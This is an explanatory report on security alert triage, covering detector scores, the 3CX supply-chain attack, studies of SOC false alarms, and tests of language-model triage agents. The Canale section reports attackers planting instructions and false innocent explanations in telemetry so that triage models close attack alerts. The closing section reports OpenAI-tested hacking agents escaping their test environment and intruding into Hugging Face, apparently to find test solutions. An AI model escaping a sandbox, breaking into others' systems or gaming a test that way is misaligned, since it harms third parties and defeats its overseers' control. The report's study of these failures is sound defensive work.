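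Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences, which combine learned and hand-written checks in several layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including probes that use many slightly different posts. The system does not return results immediately, so spammers find it hard to tell which change worked. Layers help less when one can overrule the rest. Permeh told Vice that Cylance's product also used signatures and hand-written rules, but that the learned model took precedence.

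### What to conclude from a low risk score

A low score means that a file resembles harmless files in the features the model measures. How much that should reassure an analyst depends on how often malware gets a low score, and on how suspicious the file was already. By Bayes' rule, a low score multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by the share of malware that gets a low score, divided by the share of harmless files that do. Suppose 99% of harmless files get a low score:

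| Chance of malware before scoring | After a low score, if 5% of malware passes | After a low score, if 88% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (an ordinary download) | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 2 (a file from a machine that an intruder has probably used) | About 5% | About 47% |

The 5% might come from a test on unaltered malware, while the 88% is close to Skylight's result. If the attacker has altered the file to evade the detector, the low score provides almost no information. An analyst usually cannot know whether this has happened, but it is more likely in a targeted intrusion than in a mass mailing of old malware.

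An analyst can therefore reasonably ignore an ordinary download with a low score, but a low score is weak grounds for clearing a file that other evidence makes suspicious. For such a file, the analyst should check where it came from, what it did when it ran, and which machines it contacted, because padding the file changes none of these. If the product shows which features lowered the score, the analyst should also consider whether an attacker could have added them. A program that inserts code into other programs and gets a low score only because of the text it contains deserves a closer look.

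## How correct alarms about 3CX were taken for false ones in 2023

A detector can also fail when it is right, because nobody believes it. In March 2023, several security products correctly flagged 3CX's desktop phone application. For about a week, 3CX and some of its customers treated the alarms as probable mistakes. They had sensible reasons for doubt, but none could rule out the kind of attack that had taken place.

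### From a tampered installer to a week of alarms

3CX sells software for making phone calls over the internet, and claims more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users. In a supply-chain compromise, attackers break into a supplier and use its product to reach its customers. In this case, one such compromise led to another. Mandiant, which 3CX hired to investigate, found that a 3CX employee had installed X_TRADER, another company's trading program, after attackers had tampered with its installer (Krebs on Security, 2023). SiliconANGLE (2023) dates the installation to April 2022 and reports that the intruders, the North Korean group Lazarus, then spent nearly a year moving through 3CX's network. They eventually reached the company's Windows and macOS software.

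The intruders altered two libraries, files of shared code that the desktop application loads. According to ReversingLabs, a security company that now sells its services to 3CX, they added encrypted code to the end of one library and changed the other, the media library ffmpeg, to run that code. 3CX signed the altered application and sent it out as a routine update. Huntress, another security company, found that the hidden code waited seven days before contacting an outside server. It could then download a program that stole system information and browser data.

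On 22 March, SentinelOne, which makes software that watches for malicious activity on computers, began to see a surge of detections. Its product quarantined the application by default, and customers who had lost their phone software asked about it on 3CX's forum. TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that moderators appeared to blame an error at SentinelOne and told customers to raise the problem with that company. ReversingLabs reports that 3CX also advised customers to exempt the application from their security tools. Products from Sophos and ESET flagged the application too, though TechTarget does not give the dates.

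Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes an email from Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, to The Register. He said his team had uploaded the application to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus engines. None of the engines flagged it, so the team considered the SentinelOne alert a false positive. They repeated the check a few days later and got the same result.

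The security company CrowdStrike publicly reported malicious activity from the application on 29 March, and 3CX told customers to uninstall it the next day. 3CX's own statement about the attack starts with "reports from a third party" on 29 March and omits the earlier alarms. But Galea admitted in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* that he had seen an alert the week before and that "we didn't take it that seriously". In its first advisory, 3CX also denied a direct breach of its development environment and blamed a library from elsewhere, which does not fit what Mandiant later found.

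The delay mattered because the attackers' code waited seven days before contacting them. Huntress dates the first sightings of the malicious updates to 22 March. A computer that installed one that day would have first contacted the attackers around 29 March, so 3CX lost the week in which removing the application would have done the most good. The known damage was small relative to the number of 3CX users. Security Affairs' *3CX Supply chain attack allowed targeting cryptocurrency companies* reports that the attackers installed a further implant at a limited number of cryptocurrency firms.

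### Did the alarms come from learned models?

The published accounts do not establish whether a learned model helped raise the alarms about 3CX. SentinelOne attributes its alarms to "behavioral detections", which means that the product reacted to what the application did rather than recognising a known bad file. Such detections can come from hand-written rules or from a learned model. *Has something changed with the Desktop Central Agent Service regarding patch mgmt*, an undated forum post by a customer, lists SentinelOne alerts labelled "Behavioral AI" and "Static AI". Those labels suggest that a learned model may have contributed to the 3CX alarms, but the alerts in the post concern a different supplier's updates.

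CrowdStrike (2023) attributes its detection to behaviour-based indicators and a list of known malicious domains, and does not mention a learned model. Darktrace, which sells anomaly detection, says it identified the activity mainly through alerts its product received from CrowdStrike and SentinelOne. Its own models also flagged some contact with the attackers' servers and some movement between machines. The case is therefore good evidence of how people respond to correct alarms, but not of how well learned detectors find supply-chain attacks.

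### Why the dismissal seemed reasonable

The application carried a valid digital signature. A company signs a program with a secret key, and a customer's computer can then check that the file came from the holder of that key and has not changed since it was signed. The attackers made their changes before 3CX signed the file, so the signature correctly showed where the application came from but did not protect customers against intruders in 3CX's own network. Apple had also notarised the Mac installer, which means Apple had scanned the file for malware and found none.

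Past experience also suggested that the alarms were false. Galea told CyberScoop that security products flagged the company's software "quite frequently" because of how internet phone applications work. At about the time of the 3CX alarms, Microsoft Defender also labelled many harmless Zoom links as malicious. Euro Security's *Backdoor in 3CX VoIP software* suggests that the volume of alerts may have led security teams to ignore valid ones. But it dates the Zoom alerts to the week the 3CX compromise became public, so they probably came too late to explain the first dismissals.

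The VirusTotal check was reasonable, but 3CX drew too much from it. To use invented figures, suppose that one in 50 alarms about a supplier's application is real, and that antivirus engines pass 99% of harmless applications and 90% of new malware that a capable group has written for one operation. A clean result then lowers the chance that the alarm is real only from one in 50 to about one in 55, which is still high for a program with millions of users. Scanning the file was a poor test of what had set off SentinelOne's alarms, because the attackers had encrypted their code and the alarms came from watching the application run. Repeating the scan with the same engines added almost nothing.

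A comparison with an earlier, clean release would have shown that the alarms were correct. ReversingLabs, which examined the files on 30 March, says the alterations were detectable this way. 3CX could have listed every file that differed between the two releases and asked which developer had made each change. For ffmpeg, it could also have built a fresh copy from the public source code, which the ffmpeg project said was clean, on a computer the intruders had not reached. Two builds of the same code can differ for innocent reasons, but a media library that runs encrypted code hidden at the end of another file is much harder to explain. ReversingLabs sells this kind of inspection and made its point with hindsight, but the comparison did not require knowing what the malware looked like.

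Customers had fewer options because they did not have 3CX's build records. They could still have asked SentinelOne which behaviour had set off the alarm and whether the previous version did the same. Running the new version for an afternoon and watching its network traffic would have misled them, because the malware waited seven days before using the network. The safest course was to leave the application in quarantine and make calls through 3CX's browser version, as the company recommended a week later.

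### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

SOC analysts decide every day whether an alarm is false, as the software supplier 3CX had to. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) examines how they decide, using an online survey of 20 practitioners followed by interviews of about an hour each with 21 people from seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. Senior managers helped to recruit the participants, so neither group was a random sample.

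In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently raised false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely. One respondent said one in 100 of those investigated, and another said 50 in 200.

The figure in the paper's title comes from a single lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Nobody counted alarms to check this, and it describes one SOC at most. Alahmadi and colleagues also concluded, again from interviews, that the alarms in the analyst's 99% were mostly benign triggers, meaning correct alerts about accepted activity. The NCSA figure for benign triggers, by contrast, comes from a count.

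These analysts used "false alarm" to mean an alert with no real security event behind it. One interviewee's example of a benign trigger, by contrast, was a rule that correctly detects vulnerable versions of Java but fires constantly because many companies knowingly keep old versions. The distinction may help explain why an earlier study that Alahmadi and colleagues cite found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a significant problem. Staff will report far fewer false positives if they do not count benign triggers.

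The boundary between a benign trigger and a false alarm is not always clear. One SOC had a customer that sold drop-leaf tables, and each sale set off an alert for SQL injection because "drop table" is also a database command. The alert resembles a benign trigger because the rule matched the words it was written to match, but it was also a false alarm because there was no database command. The SOC could not switch the rule off, because the same words appear in real attacks.

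An analyst may reasonably discount a tool's next alert after a false alarm, where the tool was wrong, but after a benign trigger, where it correctly reported odd but acceptable behaviour, the analyst still needs an innocent explanation for the behaviour in each new alert. Galea's remark about phone applications suggests that many of the earlier alarms were benign triggers. The remark explained why such applications get flagged in general, but not what this version had started to do on 22 March.

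Analysts often lack the information they need to explain an alert. One team investigated a surge of unfamiliar network traffic and learned that colleagues at the next desks had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Another spent time on a large flow of data to an outside company before discovering that its customer had just bought that company. Commercial tools can make this worse by keeping their rules secret. An interviewee complained that some alerts came with only a one-sentence description, and said he could not have much respect for a tool that didn't show why it had raised an alert.

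### Whether false alarms make analysts worse

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention or willingness to respond that can follow a long run of alerts that needed no action. Alahmadi and colleagues call it alarm burnout and open their paper with a well-known possible example. In 2013, a new malware detector at the American retailer Target raised an alarm about the program stealing customers' card data. A SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also switched off the feature that would have deleted the malware automatically.

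Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a failure came from tiredness, a reasonable expectation that the alarm was false, or something else. 3CX, for instance, checked its alarm twice but used a weak method. An experiment can at least vary the share of false alarms while holding other things constant.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested 52 volunteers, recruited mainly through university computing mailing lists and security courses in North Carolina. Each played a junior analyst who had to escalate or dismiss 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which someone logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins. In one example, a user logged in from Seattle and Moscow within 1.75 hours. Some alarms had innocent causes, such as a virtual private network that made the user seem to be elsewhere. A playbook explained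 how to judge the alarms and listed typical travel times.

Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. Participants did not know which group they were in and received no feedback on whether their decisions were right. The researchers excluded one person who failed an attention check.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
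| Real and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Median recall | 83% | 86% |
| Median precision of escalations | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Average share of correct decisions | 75% | 76% |

The difference in recall was not statistically significant, but this does not prove that false alarms did not harm detection. Average recall was lower in the 86% group (69% versus 78%), and each participant saw only seven real alarms, so a single miss lowered a participant's recall by 14 percentage points.

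Precision fell by 47 percentage points, which the paper's abstract gives as "47%". Most or all of the fall follows from the rarity of real alarms, although the paper treats it as a loss of accuracy. If the people in the 50% group had judged the 86% group's alarms exactly as well as their own, they would have escalated five or six of the seven real alarms and between nine and 12 of the 43 false ones, depending on which of the published averages is used. Their precision would have been between 30% and 40%, close to the 86% group's. The two groups also made nearly equal shares of correct decisions, which suggests that they judged individual alarms about equally well.

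The extra time is better evidence of harm, since the 86% group took about 40% longer to deal with the same number of alarms. Its members may have seen too few real attacks to learn what one looked like. Alternatively, false alarms may take longer to judge, in which case the group's higher share of them would explain the delay. The researchers had not yet compared decision times for the two kinds of alarm.

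Roden's 2019 master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, seems to describe the same experiment but gives the higher false alarm rate as 96% and reports recall near 100% in that group. The later paper's figures are easier to trust because it gives the number of alarms of each kind, and 43 out of 50 is 86%.

Neither version tests fatigue as working analysts experience it. The sessions lasted under an hour, and the 86% group did not report more frustration or effort than the other. Two other experiments cited in the 2023 paper are more worrying. In one, people became worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer, and the effect was marked when only 1% were malicious. In the other, participants practised on alarms of which either 52% or 12% were real threats, then all took a test in which 32% were real. Those who had practised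 with more threats caught more of them and mistook fewer false alarms for real ones. The share of threats in the test was the same for both groups, so it cannot explain the difference. Seeing few real threats during practice seems to have left people less able to recognise them.

### Fewer alerts or better evidence

Because attacks are so rare, a SOC cannot expect to eliminate false alarms, but it can reduce the number that reach its analysts by raising thresholds, rewriting loose rules, or creating exceptions for known activity. Exceptions are attractive because benign triggers repeat, but they also remove any correct alerts they cover. A customer who had responded to earlier alarms by exempting everything 3CX had signed would have received no warning on 22 March, and the security product would have let the malware run.

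A narrower exception is safer. It might apply only to one exact version of a file and one kind of behaviour, so that it lapses when the supplier releases an update. Someone must then review the alert again after every update. This is tedious, but a supply-chain attack usually arrives in an update, so it is a sensible time to check.

The other remedy is to give analysts better evidence with each alert. Alahmadi and colleagues recommend alerts that are reliable and explainable, support the analyst's reasoning, include context about the organisation, and adapt to different networks. For example, a detector that took account of a customer's working week would not flag the lack of traffic on a Friday in Dubai. The recommendations are plausible, but the study did not test them. They also concern machine-learning tools specifically, which only two of the 20 survey respondents used.

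Evidence takes time to read. At NCSA, where a team of nine was left with about 13,764 alerts a day, one extra minute per alert would add 229 hours of work a day. Detailed evidence is therefore practical only after a SOC has reduced the number of alerts or decided which ones deserve a closer look. Detailed evidence also does not guarantee good decisions. Participants in the login experiment had the relevant facts and a playbook but still misjudged about a quarter of the alarms, although most of them were not professionals.

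A more serious risk is that accurate evidence can wrongly reassure an analyst. An "enriched" alert about the 3CX application might have shown a valid signature, a well-known supplier, a clean VirusTotal result and a history of dismissed alarms, all of which would have made the correct alarm look even more like a mistake. Analysts can also defer too readily to an automated verdict of "benign".

Analysts would have benefited from a description of the behaviour that set off the alarm, but not from more context of this kind, because none of it concerned that behaviour. If the alert had shown that a media library was decrypting hidden code from another file and running it, the fact that phone applications often get flagged would not have been an adequate reason to close it.

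## What language models filter out and lose when they close alerts

At 3CX, people dismissed correct alarms. Vendors now sell language-model agents that make the same kind of decision. In tests, these agents removed most false alarms but also closed many correct ones. The number of attacks an agent misses depends largely on the evidence it collects and on which alerts the team lets it close.

### How a triage agent works

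An agent is a language model that can call other software, such as a log search, and use the result to choose its next step. Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage*, the manual for a commercial product, describes a typical process for triaging alerts. The product gathers the logs around an alert, looks up addresses and files in threat intelligence services such as VirusTotal, and checks whether the user or program is behaving unusually. It then sends an outside language model a summary without the raw logs or sensitive details, so the model cannot detect anything the summary omits.

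Each alert receives one of four verdicts: true positive, benign true positive (real but harmless activity), false positive or inconclusive. The analyst sees the verdict with a short explanation and a list of findings, and can override the verdict.

Some products also close the alert. Elastic, which sells log-search software, lets a team choose which detection rules the agent covers and set the confidence required to close an alert. A fixed query can handle some alerts before they reach the model. In one of Elastic's examples, the query closes an alert if the same network address had a successful low-risk login in the past 24 hours. The query is predictable and takes little compute, but an intruder working from an employee's laptop would share the employee's address, so the query could close that alert too.

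### Fewer false alarms and fewer attacks caught

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measures what triage removes in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The company has 200 employees, 343 devices and 35 kinds of log. The simulator produces ordinary work, 26 types of attack, and harmless activity that resembles attacks, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. The simulator also records which events belong to an attack, so Canale could compare each verdict with the truth instead of with an analyst's opinion.

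The main test covered two simulated days. Detectors combined about 4,700 weak signals a day into 85 alerts. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the underlying events and context such as the person's role, usual hours and on-call status. It returned a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, the events it relied on, and a summary of at most two sentences. A "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

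Canale tested two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the more expensive Gemini 4, and scored them on the last day and a half. That period had 73 attacks, and the detectors had caught 39 of them. For 59 of the period's 114 alerts, the events shown to the model included part of an attack.

| | Recall | False positives a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
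| No language model | 0.53 | 32.7 | – | – |
| Flash-lite | 0.30 | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 0.37 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, with rare severe alerts bypassing it | 0.41 | 2.0 | 22 of 59 | 9 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, running its own searches | 0.41 | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

An attack counts as lost only if the model closes every alert about it, so the numbers in the last column are smaller than those in the column before. Over the day and a half, Gemini 4 removed 44 false alarms and lost 12 attacks, or about one attack for every four false alarms. Precision rose from 57% to 88%, so a team that judged the model only by the alerts left in the queue would see a large improvement and would not notice the missing attacks.

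These mistakes were hard to detect from the model's answers. Every event it cited was real, and a second run produced the same verdict on all 169 alerts, including those from the warm-up period. Its stated confidence was also a poor guide. Canale measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Flash-lite scored 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18.

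Context about the organisation helped. When Canale removed the details about roles, hours and devices, flash-lite's recall fell from 0.30 to 0.21, and false positives did not fall.

The main test is small. Gemini 4 lost 12 of 39 attacks, and with sampling error alone, its true loss rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 46%. But flash-lite's recall averaged 0.33 over three simulated runs, so its poor result was not just bad luck.

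### Limiting what the model may close

Canale then added a fixed rule that let the model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the detectors' own risk score was below 0.9. With flash-lite, the rule recovered six of the 17 lost attacks and added 4.6 false positives a day.

A redesigned system did much better. Its detectors were tuned to the company and linked alerts about related people, devices and services. The system sent rare severe alerts and those with a high risk score straight to analysts, so the model could not close them. Over three runs, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those would have reached an analyst regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, and it cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

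It still closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity. The attacks stayed visible because each had set off at least one other alert. Similarly, most of the alerts that Sophos wrongly closed were not the only trace of the underlying events. On three new runs, Gemini 4 lost four attacks. The design therefore keeps attacks visible more reliably when they leave several traces than when they leave only one.

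### Misleading text in the telemetry

Attackers write some of the data that a triage model reads, including file names, commands and the reasons people give when they ask for special access. Canale's instructions told the model to treat all this text as data, never as instructions. Orders planted in the text had almost no effect. They caused flash-lite to close one attack and Gemini 4 to close none.

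Plausible innocent explanations worked better. In this test, another language model played the attacker. It wrote an explanation into the fields an attacker would control, received only the verdict, and tried again if the alert stayed open. Flash-lite closed the alerts for 19 of 46 attacks without planted text, and the explanations led it to close 15 of the other 27 within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed four of 28 without planted text. With it, the model closed four of the remaining 24, all on the first attempt.

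Telling a model to treat text as data cannot stop a false explanation from misleading it, because the explanation is itself data. A better defence would be to check the explanation against a record the attacker cannot edit, such as the organisation's list of approved changes. Repeated attempts are also risky for the attacker, because more than 80% of attempts led the model to call the activity malicious.

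The same attacker tried to hide seven attacks from the redesigned system and failed each time. It twice got an alert closed, but another alert about the same attack stayed open. Seven attacks are too few to show that the method is safe.

### Closing an alert because a search found nothing

In most of Canale's tests, software chose the evidence before the model saw the alert. An agent that searches for its own evidence can fail by looking in the wrong place. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) studies this with ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark in which the agent starts with a single alert and has to search the logs for everything else.

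The logs came from the same family of simulated company networks as the smaller tests of STRAL. One network produced the sample of 1,247 alerts over four days, and 225 of them (18%) belonged to an attack. Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organising an investigation, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the simplest, the model made up to three searches and then decided. In others, it searched for longer, took a majority vote of three investigations, or reviewed its own conclusions. The simplest method did best but missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%), while the worst missed 70.2%.

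Many of the missed attacks followed searches that returned nothing. In one method, the agent chose each search based on the previous result. It closed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records and 30.3% when it found some. An empty result may only mean that the agent used the wrong name or searched the wrong hour.

Across all five methods, agents that had found no records closed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts. Attacks made up 18.4% of these closures, almost exactly their share of the whole sample, so the agents would have done as well by closing alerts at random. An empty search was therefore no reason to close an alert. This doesn't prove that the empty searches caused the misses, since some attacks may be both harder to search for and harder to recognise.

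Asking a model to review its own conclusion made its verdicts less accurate. During review, one method corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. The agents also did not consistently search more before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody may look at a closed alert again.

### AIDA's separate review and stricter standard

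Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA around these failures. It divides each investigation among four parts:

- The Strategist plans up to five searches, then commits to a verdict and cites the evidence for it.
- The Executor, which is ordinary software without a language model, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
- The Adversary looks for contradictions and missing evidence. It sees the verdict and the search results but not the Strategist's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the same mistake.
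- The Judge compares the two sides and closes the alert, escalates it or orders another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

Escalating an alert requires concrete evidence of malicious activity, while closing one requires either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or a complete enough investigation. A search that returns nothing is not enough by itself to close an alert.

In one example, the Strategist recommended escalating an alert because a mail account had seven logins in three minutes. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins and no logins from outside the company, which was consistent with a mail program reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

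AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and raised 12 false alarms. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the five earlier methods, but nearly all of those alerts were for real attacks. It ran about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

The separate review does not seem to explain the fall in missed attacks. All 31 times the Judge overruled the Strategist, it closed a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. It never reversed the Strategist's dismissal of an attack, and it never ordered another round of searches. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system. Adding the Adversary and the Judge cut false alarms from five to one.

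The better recall therefore probably came from the Strategist's own searches and its instructions to treat an empty result as a gap to fill. Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack, which may also have helped.

The scores also make the sample look harder than it was. Two rules about web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did on both counts. The agents did not know this, so comparing them with each other is still fair. But the test provides little evidence about whether AIDA can separate an attack from harmless activity that sets off the same rule.

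A second simulation had a wider range of attacks and a lower base rate, with 20 attack alerts among 337. AIDA caught 19 and raised two false alarms. For the attack it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a large scan, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge accepted this incomplete evidence.

### Attack types the model was not shown

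New kinds of attack can evade the detectors, so that no alert reaches the language model. Canale's redesigned system caught 88% of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but only 17% of attacks of types written afterwards. Most of the attacks it missed never produced an alert.

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to do the triage, and left ten attack types out of its training. After one pass through the training examples, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about unfamiliar types and 11% of those about familiar ones. A second pass reduced these figures to 13% and 2%. But reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each answer, raised the share of unfamiliar attack alerts that the model closed to between 43% and 86% in six runs.

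The scoring may explain this. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point, and sending it to an analyst earned 0. Closing an attack cost 1 point, and sending it to an analyst earned 0.5. If *p* is the chance that an alert is an attack, the average scores are

closing: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

sending to an analyst: 0.5*p*

Closing an alert scores higher whenever *p*, the probability that it is an attack, is below 0.4, so the scheme favours closing an alert with a one-in-three chance of being an attack. Canale treats this as a hypothesis. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large should have lowered the cut-off to about 0.15, but the results were mixed.

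The trained models also gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, so a rule based on confidence could not stop them. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* similarly reports that once a model has reasoned to a verdict, it is nearly always close to certain. The company therefore trained a separate model to estimate the chance that the verdict is correct.

*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) studies unfamiliar attacks on websites. Its models screen individual web requests and pass suspicious ones to a slower system or a person, a step before alert triage. The researchers left one of seven attack families out of training at a time and allowed each model to escalate 5% of harmless requests.

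One of the families was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside a website's own folders. A classifier trained without examples of path traversal gave 37–60% of these attacks less than a 5% chance of being malicious, depending on the training run. Sending uncertain cases to a person would not have caught them, because the classifier scored them as almost certainly harmless. When the training data included path traversal, the same classifier escalated nearly all of it.

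Two commercial models, Jev and Clef, return a probability without any training on the task. They escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family, but their makers may have trained them on these public attacks. Jev did escalate all nine attacks published after its release, and Clef escalated four of the five published after its release. But Jev also escalated 37% of requests in which the researchers had replaced the attack with a harmless value, so some of its success came from recognising the shape of the request instead of the attack.

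### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Few of these experiments use real alerts, but *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) uses four kinds from a large company's SOC. Its agent follows written instructions that a language model keeps revising, using analysts' past decisions. The system accepts a revision only if the agent still escalates every alert that analysts had escalated in a set of 100. If no version passes, people handle the alerts. On 150 later alerts of each kind, the agent caught every threat for three kinds and 80.7% of threats for the fourth.

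| | Data | What the model decides | Share that are attacks | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canale, main test | Simulated company | Whether to close an alert that combines several signals | 57% of alerts | 31–44% of detected attacks |
| Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA | Two simulated networks | Whether to close an alert after searching the logs | 18% and 6% of alerts | 3.1% and 5% of attack alerts |
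| Kisielewicz and colleagues, Jev and Clef | Real browsing with attacks inserted | Whether to escalate a web request | Set by the researchers | At most 2.4% of any family |
| Chen and colleagues | Real alerts from one company | Whether to close an alert | 3–44% of alerts | None in three tests, 19% in the fourth |

AIDA's 3.1% does not show that it would have lost fewer attacks than Gemini 4 in Canale's company. Most of the attack alerts in AIDA's main test came from noisy scans of a website, while many of Canale's attacks misused employees' legitimate access. Canale's figure also counts whole attacks, and an attack that sets off several alerts can still be caught after one wrong verdict. One of Chen's tests had only five threats, so missing one would have cut recall to 80%.

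Real attacks make up a large share of the alerts in every test except some of Chen's. If only one alert in 1,000 were real, and each system kept the error rates from its main test, precision (the share of alerts passed to analysts that are real) would be low. AIDA escalated 96.9% of attack alerts and 1.2% of harmless ones, so its precision would be about 8%. Gemini 4 kept 64% of the alerts in which the attack was visible to it and 10% of false alarms, so its precision would be about 0.6%. Both would greatly shorten the queue, but most of the remaining alerts would still be harmless.

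### What 99.7% agreement means

Stellar Cyber advertises that its product reached the same verdict as human analysts 99.7% of the time in customer trials covering 138,475 alerts over 124 days. The company calls the study independent, but the findings came from reports that customers submitted at the end of their trials, according to Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*.

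The published counts conflict. Stellar Cyber says the product closed 64% of the 138,475 alerts as false positives, or about 88,600. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* reports only 8,047 closures, which it gives as 64% of the verdicts. That implies about 12,600 verdicts, or 9% of the alerts. The 1,875 escalations it reports are 15% of 12,600, which matches the company's other percentage, so 12,600 is probably the correct number of verdicts.

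According to its manual, the product by default automatically analyses only cases with a severity score of at least 75, up to 560 a day. This could explain the gap, but the trials may have used other settings.

If the 99.7% refers to 12,600 verdicts, the product and the analysts disagreed on about 38 of them. Even if the analysts considered all 38 alerts real and the product did not, the product would have missed only about 2% of the alerts the analysts considered real. That would be an excellent result if the analysts were right.

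An agent's rate of agreement with analysts, like the Sophos error rate, cannot show whether the analysts were right. Suppose 10,000 alerts include 100 about attacks, and 30 of those 100 involve a remote-access tool whose alerts analysts always close. An agent closes the same 30 and escalates the other 70, as the analysts do, but it also escalates 30 harmless alerts that the analysts would have closed. It disagrees with the analysts on 30 alerts in 10,000, so agreement is 99.7%, even though both missed 30% of the attack alerts.

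An agent is more likely to share analysts' mistakes if it learns from the same analysts it is compared with. Before one of Elastic's agents decides on an alert, it reads how analysts closed earlier alerts from the same rule and the notes they left. Stellar Cyber's product adjusts its checks when analysts override it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels they used reflect one company's tolerance for risk "rather than a universal ground truth". Learning from analysts is a sensible way for an agent to find out which odd behaviour an organisation accepts, but any mistakes the agent copies from them will raise its agreement score.

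It also matters whether the analysts reached their verdicts before or after seeing the product's, since people may accept the answer they are shown. Stellar Cyber does not say which in its announcement. The company keeps a human review step and, in its manual, recommends looking first at alerts marked as true positives or inconclusive. Attacks wrongly closed as false positives are in neither group, although the company also advises reviewing false positives regularly.

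A buyer could ask analysts to judge a large random sample of closed alerts without showing them the product's verdict. Even if they found no attacks among 300 closures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% confidence limit is roughly three divided by the sample size), or about 80 attacks among 8,047 closures. The analysts might also overlook the same attacks as before, so a red team exercise would be a useful second check.

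## How the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was detected and answered

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, was already using a language model to sort its security signals when an intruder broke in during July 2026. The company's software detected the intruder but apparently failed to alert anyone urgently, and outsiders have checked only parts of the language-model reconstruction of the attack. Commentators cite the case as evidence that a model can detect an intrusion, that the company responded well, and that language models can reconstruct an attack accurately, but each claim needs its own evidence.

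The intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, with their usual safety restrictions loosened. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems from an outside machine. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the solutions to the test, ExploitGym. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary in which Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seem to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test.

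### From the first action to the last

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a much more detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, gives clock times for the main steps. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) describes what Hugging Face and OpenAI did afterwards.

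The agents spent the first two days elsewhere. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, puts their time inside Hugging Face at about two and a half days. He also reports that they took about 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator control over several clusters, or groups of machines. Counting back from the known times gives the two estimates in this table:

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
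|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, 02:28 | First recorded action, outside Hugging Face |
| Friday 10 July | Low-volume reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July, about 02:00 (estimate) | The agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| Saturday 11 July, about 09:45 (estimate) | They run their own code on a machine there |
| Saturday 11 July, 21:23 | They join the company's internal network |
| Saturday 11 July, 22:43 | They gain administrator control over several clusters |
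| Sunday 12 July | They use stolen credentials and reach the systems that hold source code |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after the security team cuts network access |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
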